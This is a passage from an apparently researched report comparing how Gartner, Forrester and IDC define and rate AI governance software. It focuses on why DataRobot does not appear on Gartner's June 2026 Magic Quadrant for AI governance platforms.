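But these differences in scope and strictness may not fully explain why the firms' ratings differ. Dataiku reports that it ranked first for AI automation in Gartner's 2026 companion report, yet it was not a Leader in a Wave that gave so much weight to automated work. Forrester and ISG disagree even more about C3 AI. C3 AI reports that Forrester gave its current product the highest score of all fifteen vendors. ISG rated C3 AI's product at or below the median in all three guides. The firms use different criteria and compare different sets of vendors, but a gap that wide suggests a buyer should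 not treat any one firm's product score as a general measure of quality.

Forrester advises against looking for a single best platform. It argues that each vendor has a "sweet spot", such as data science, workflows or industry solutions, and that most large companies will need several platforms. On that view, a bank that builds its own credit models has good reason to start with Gartner's chart, where DataRobot does well, while an insurer that wants AI agents to process claims would learn more from Forrester's.

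## What do analysts count as AI governance tooling, and does DataRobot qualify?

Gartner, Forrester and IDC have all compared AI governance software separately from the platforms that companies use to build AI. Whether DataRobot qualifies as AI governance tooling depends on the definition. IDC named it a Leader in AI governance in 2023, but Gartner's first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms, published in June 2026, omits DataRobot and most other data science vendors. Since 2021, Gartner's definition has moved from tools for managing a company's own models towards tools for overseeing all the AI a company uses.

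### How Gartner's definition changed

Gartner originally covered this software under AI trust, risk and security management (AI TRiSM), its name for the tools and practices that keep AI systems reliable, secure and within policy. It published Market Guides for AI TRiSM in September 2021, January 2023 and February 2025.

According to HPE, the 2021 guide covered tools for explaining models, protecting AI data, operating models (ModelOps), detecting anomalies in data and resisting attacks. Fiddler, a vendor of explainability and anomaly detection tools, quotes Gartner's definitions of both. Explainability tools clarify for a particular audience how a model works. For example, they might show a loan officer why a model turned down an applicant. Anomaly detection tools monitor the data that reaches a live model, and might raise an alert when applicants' incomes no longer resemble those in the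 training data.

Gartner didn't call any of these tool types governance. The closest was ModelOps, which it defined as focused mainly on the governance and life cycle management of all of a company's models. That was similar to DataRobot's business. But Gartner warned that most AI platforms would lack some of the functions in the guide, and said companies would typically need a portfolio of specialist tools.

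In 2023 Gartner reduced the market to four categories, which Seldon lists:

- **Explainability and model monitoring.** These tools explain a model's behaviour and check live models for drift, unfairness and leaked or poisoned data.
- **Privacy.** A typical tool might mask customers' names before a model trains on their records.
- **ModelOps.** Such a tool might record which version of a model is in use and restore the previous one if it fails.
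- **AI application security.** These tools protect AI from attack, for example from inputs that someone has designed to fool a model.

Combessie (2023), in *Giskard mentioned as a significant vendor in Gartner's Market Guide*, counts 14 vendors in the explainability and model monitoring category alone.

The 2025 guide replaced the categories with four layers. Mindgard's *Gartner AI TRiSM Market Guide* (2025) describes what each layer does. The examples below are invented.

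| Layer | What the tools do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI governance | Catalogue, evaluate and document all the AI in a company | A register shows who owns each model and when it last passed a test |
| AI runtime inspection and enforcement | Check what AI systems receive, produce and do as it happens | A filter stops a chatbot from revealing an account number |
| Information governance | Classify data and control which of it AI systems can reach | An office assistant cannot open salary files for staff who lack permission |
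| Infrastructure and stack | Apply ordinary IT security to AI systems | A vault protects the keys that programs use to call a model |

ModelOps is no longer a heading, and governance has its own layer. The catalogue in that layer has to include AI that a company buys and AI features inside other software, as well as the models it builds. A company can't enforce its policies on AI it doesn't know it has, which helps to explain the wider scope. Lasso Security (2025) quotes Gartner's forecast that, through 2026, at least 80% of unauthorised AI transactions would result from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing information, rather than from malicious attacks.

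Gartner regarded the top two layers as new and the bottom two as traditional technology applied to AI. *Credo AI Featured in 2025 Gartner Market Guide* (Singh and Sanders, 2025) quotes it as saying that governance and runtime enforcement were "coalescing to form a distinct, unique segment". Gartner gave AI governance platforms their own Market Guide that November. Guides to neighbouring markets followed in 2026. One, which Sayari (2026) dates to February, covers AI evaluation and observability. Another, described by Polygraf AI, covers "guardian agents", software that supervises AI agents and blocks risky actions. There is no public sign of a fourth AI TRiSM guide, and these narrower guides may have taken its place.

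It is unconfirmed whether Gartner named DataRobot as a representative vendor in any of the three AI TRiSM guides, or in which category. DataRobot's model management tools would fit under ModelOps, but a Market Guide lists only example vendors, so Gartner could have left DataRobot out. DataRobot's industry recognition page, which lists honours from 2022 to 2024, has no AI TRiSM entry. This is only weak evidence that Gartner did not name the company, because the page also omits IDC's 2023 governance rating, which DataRobot announced in a press release.

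### What the 2024 governance score measured

DataRobot's best governance result from Gartner came in June 2024, in a Critical Capabilities report on data science and machine learning (DSML) platforms. DataRobot reported that it scored 4.10 out of 5 on the governance use case, the highest of 18 vendors. The report focused on machine learning engineering, the work of turning models into dependable software.

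DataRobot's announcement describes six of the company's own features, including audit trails, automatic compliance documents and a catalogue of AI assets, but doesn't give the features or weights behind Gartner's score. The six may overlap with what Gartner rated, but the list is DataRobot's. Gartner rated DataRobot the best of these platforms for a buyer who cared most about governance. The score does not compare DataRobot with specialist governance products, which were outside the report's market, so the heading "The Leader in AI Governance" on DataRobot's *2024 Gartner Critical Capabilities™ for Data Science and Machine Learning Platforms* is too broad.

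Governance no longer seems to be a use case in the 2026 edition. Gartner's public summary lists 19 topics without saying which are features and which are use cases. "Governance, Risk, and Project Mgmt." is ninth, between model management and a technique for connecting language models to documents. The last five topics are insights generation, MLOps, composite AI, AI engineering and AI automation. These are probably the use cases, since Gartner normally chooses three to seven use cases and Dataiku has reported ranking first for AI automation.

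If so, Gartner still rates each platform's governance but no longer publishes a ranking for buyers who put governance first. Clients could build their own by changing the weights. Without a newer published ranking, buyers can't assume that DataRobot still holds the first place it earned in 2024.

### The first Magic Quadrant for AI governance platforms

Gartner published this chart on 16 June 2026, six days before the DSML chart on which DataRobot is a Leader. OneTrust, one of the vendors, describes where all 13 stand:

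| Quadrant | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Leaders | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo |
| Challengers | Holistic AI |
| Visionaries | Airia, Credo AI, ModelOp, Monitaur, OneTrust |
| Niche Players | Cranium AI, Relyance AI, Saidot, SAP |

The list includes both governance specialists such as Credo AI and large software companies such as SAP and ServiceNow. IBM ranks highest for both execution and vision.

Gartner Peer Insights' *AI Governance Platforms Reviews and Ratings* gives a definition of the market with features that Gartner updated in November 2025. The Magic Quadrant may word it slightly differently. These platforms help an organisation keep its AI within its own policies, regulations and industry standards, and they cover AI that the organisation builds, AI inside bought software and AI that employees bring in themselves. Gartner lists eight mandatory features:

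- an inventory of all AI uses, models and agents, including software services with AI inside them;
- workflows for assessing and approving new uses;
- risk management, with content on laws and standards such as the EU AI Act;
- automatic enforcement of policies while AI is running;
- audit trails;
- collection of evidence, such as test results;
- records of which data each AI system uses;
- connections to other tools, such as those for monitoring models or managing data.

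Gartner's companion report to the Magic Quadrant scores the same market on 13 capabilities and four use cases. Holistic AI quotes its finding that more than 100 vendors market AI governance capabilities, but that few products meet the full needs of large organisations because the market is still "nascent". That description is surprising because Gartner reserves the Magic Quadrant format for established markets. It is also hard to reconcile with Credo AI's *AI Governance finally has a Magic Quadrant*, which presents the chart as a sign of a mature market.

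Holistic AI says Gartner gave it the highest score for the AI risk and compliance use case, 3.90 out of 5. This is lower than DataRobot's 4.10 for governance in 2024, but the two scores can't be meaningfully compared because Gartner was rating different features for different buyers two years apart.

### Why might DataRobot be absent?

Of the 18 vendors in Gartner's 2026 DSML evaluation, only IBM also appears on the governance chart. DataRobot is missing, as are Amazon, Databricks, Dataiku, Domino Data Lab, Google, Microsoft and SAS. Gartner had praised Domino and SAS for governance or model risk in 2025, so DataRobot's absence is unlikely to be due to a weakness specific to DataRobot. But Gartner's 2025 profile of DataRobot didn't mention either subject, and Gartner might have left it out even if it had defined the market more broadly.

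The definition is a more likely reason. DataRobot advertises audit trails, compliance documents, a catalogue and live intervention, which correspond to several of Gartner's mandatory features. The catalogue also accepts AI that customers built elsewhere. But DataRobot's 2024 description has little on some other requirements, such as assessing the risks of AI built into suppliers' software. IBM, by contrast, sells a separate product, watsonx.governance, which also covers AI on other companies' platforms.

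A separate product is not enough by itself, since Microsoft sells one too. Being a data science platform doesn't always rule a product out of the category, either. Gartner Peer Insights includes both Domino's platform and Microsoft Purview among the AI governance products with customer reviews. DataRobot isn't among the reviewed products there, although customers have reviewed it hundreds of times as a data science platform. A category on a review site is probably easier to get into than a Magic Quadrant, so Domino's presence shows only that the two markets overlap.

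Gartner's entry rules may also have kept DataRobot out. Monitaur reports that 13 vendors worldwide met the criteria, but doesn't list the criteria in its announcement. Gartner requires a minimum amount of revenue or number of customers for DSML platforms. If it set a similar minimum for governance software alone, which is only a guess, a vendor that sells governance as part of a larger platform might struggle to show that it qualified.

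DataRobot could also have chosen not to take part, as it did in 2018, but all 17 missing DSML vendors are unlikely to have refused separately. Gartner's market definition or entry rules best explain the overall pattern. Gartner has not publicly said why DataRobot in particular is absent.

### IDC and Forrester draw the line differently

Other firms' governance comparisons show how much the choice of market matters:

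| Firm and date | Vendors | Leaders include | DataRobot |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, November 2023 | 10 | DataRobot | Leader |
| Forrester, third quarter of 2025 | 10 | Credo AI and IBM (the only two) | Not a Leader; inclusion unconfirmed |
| IDC, December 2025 | 20 | Databricks, Dataiku, Microsoft | Inclusion unconfirmed |
| Gartner, June 2026 | 13 | IBM, ServiceNow, Truyo (the only three) | Absent |

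The 2023 assessment was IDC's first of AI governance platforms. DataRobot (2023) reported that IDC credited the company with long experience in regulated industries and continuous innovation. An extract from DataRobot shows that IDC also liked how customers could manage all their models in one place, "regardless of where they are built or hosted". The assessment clearly supports counting DataRobot as a governance platform, but it concerns models and predates most companies' use of AI agents.

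IDC called DataRobot's approach to governance "comprehensive" in 2023. The same sentence appears word for word in the extract DataRobot published from IDC's 2024 assessment of machine learning operations, so a buyer should count the two as one judgement.

IDC's next governance assessment, by Schubmehl and Kuppuswamy (2025), covered "unified" platforms that govern traditional machine learning, generative AI and agents together. A vendor needed at least 25 customers for its governance platform and had to operate in North America and one other region. The definition centres on the life cycle of AI models, which suits companies that make development platforms. Databricks (Wiley, Gossain and Vargas, *Databricks Named a Leader in the IDC MarketScape*) and Dataiku (2025) both announced that IDC had named them Leaders. Neither company appears on Gartner's governance chart from six months later. IDC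 evidently counts development platforms with built-in governance as competitors in this market, so DataRobot's absence from Gartner's chart does not settle whether it sells AI governance software.

Forrester's approach is closer to Gartner's. It defines the market as software that can govern an inventory of AI assets and assess their risks, according to Spotlight's *The Forrester Wave™: AI Governance Solutions, Q3 2025*. Forrester thinks the best predictor of a complete product is whether the vendor started with governance as its core mission. If that is right, DataRobot would be at a disadvantage, because it started with automated model building. But IBM is a large exception, since it became a Leader without starting in AI governance.

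Forrester's reasons for excluding other vendors show that it is easy to read too much into an absence. According to Spotlight, Forrester left out OneTrust because too few Forrester clients mentioned the company and its product was incomplete, and ModelOp because it had limited market presence and visibility to clients. Alation released its governance features after the 14 May 2025 deadline. About a year later, Gartner placed both OneTrust and ModelOp among its Visionaries.

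### Governance inside the platform, or a layer above it?

DataRobot sells governance as part of the software customers use to build and run AI. It argues that controls work best when they follow a model from the first experiment through testing to daily use. Dataiku similarly describes governance as part of everyday AI operations "rather than a separate layer".

Credo AI argues that governance is its own discipline and needs a dedicated platform that covers every model, application and agent. It also distinguishes governance from AI security, which it says includes inspecting live traffic. Gartner's definition separates the two less clearly, since it requires governance platforms to enforce policies at runtime.

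A bank might build its own model to score loan applications and buy a customer service chatbot from a software company. If it builds the credit model on DataRobot, the platform can trace the training data, keep every version of the model, test it and produce documents for an auditor. Once the model is live, the platform can warn staff when new applications differ from the training data. These checks would be hard to reproduce with an outside tool that lacked access to the same data and records.

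The chatbot is harder to govern through DataRobot. The bank doesn't have the chatbot's training data and may not know which model it uses. DataRobot's catalogue might record that the chatbot exists, and the platform could screen its answers if the supplier let the bank route conversations through DataRobot. Without that access, the bank would have very little control over the chatbot.

A separate layer would let the bank's compliance staff put both systems in one inventory, give each an owner and a risk rating, and hold back the chatbot until the supplier had answered their questions. Some of these products also search for "shadow AI", meaning AI systems that staff use without telling anyone. A separate layer would also let the department that checks the credit model work without relying on a system that the modelling team controls. Careful access rights inside a development platform could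 achieve some of the same separation.

The separate layer's weakness is that much of its evidence comes from elsewhere. If the bank's data scientists tested the credit model for bias on a badly chosen sample, the layer might record that the model passed, and somebody who understood the model would still have to notice the mistake. Neither kind of tool can inspect the chatbot's training data unless the supplier provides it.

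Gartner's statements support parts of both views. Credo AI quotes a Gartner forecast that 75% of AI platforms would include governance and responsible AI capabilities by 2027, which suggests that built-in tools will become normal. But in 2025 Gartner also advised companies to stay independent of any single AI model or hosting provider, advice that ModelOp (2025) uses to promote its own vendor-neutral product. A bank that relied wholly on one platform's controls would find that advice harder to follow, because replacing the platform could mean replacing the controls too.

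On 2 July 2026, about two weeks after Gartner's governance chart appeared, DataRobot announced that it was extending governance beyond the public cloud to companies' own data centres, edge devices and networks cut off from the internet, according to Futurum Group's *Can DataRobot’s Unified AI Governance Break the Silo Trap for Enterprise AI?*. That would help the bank if it ran its credit model in its own data centre, but it wouldn't help with the chatbot if that ran on the supplier's servers and the supplier gave the bank no way to monitor it.
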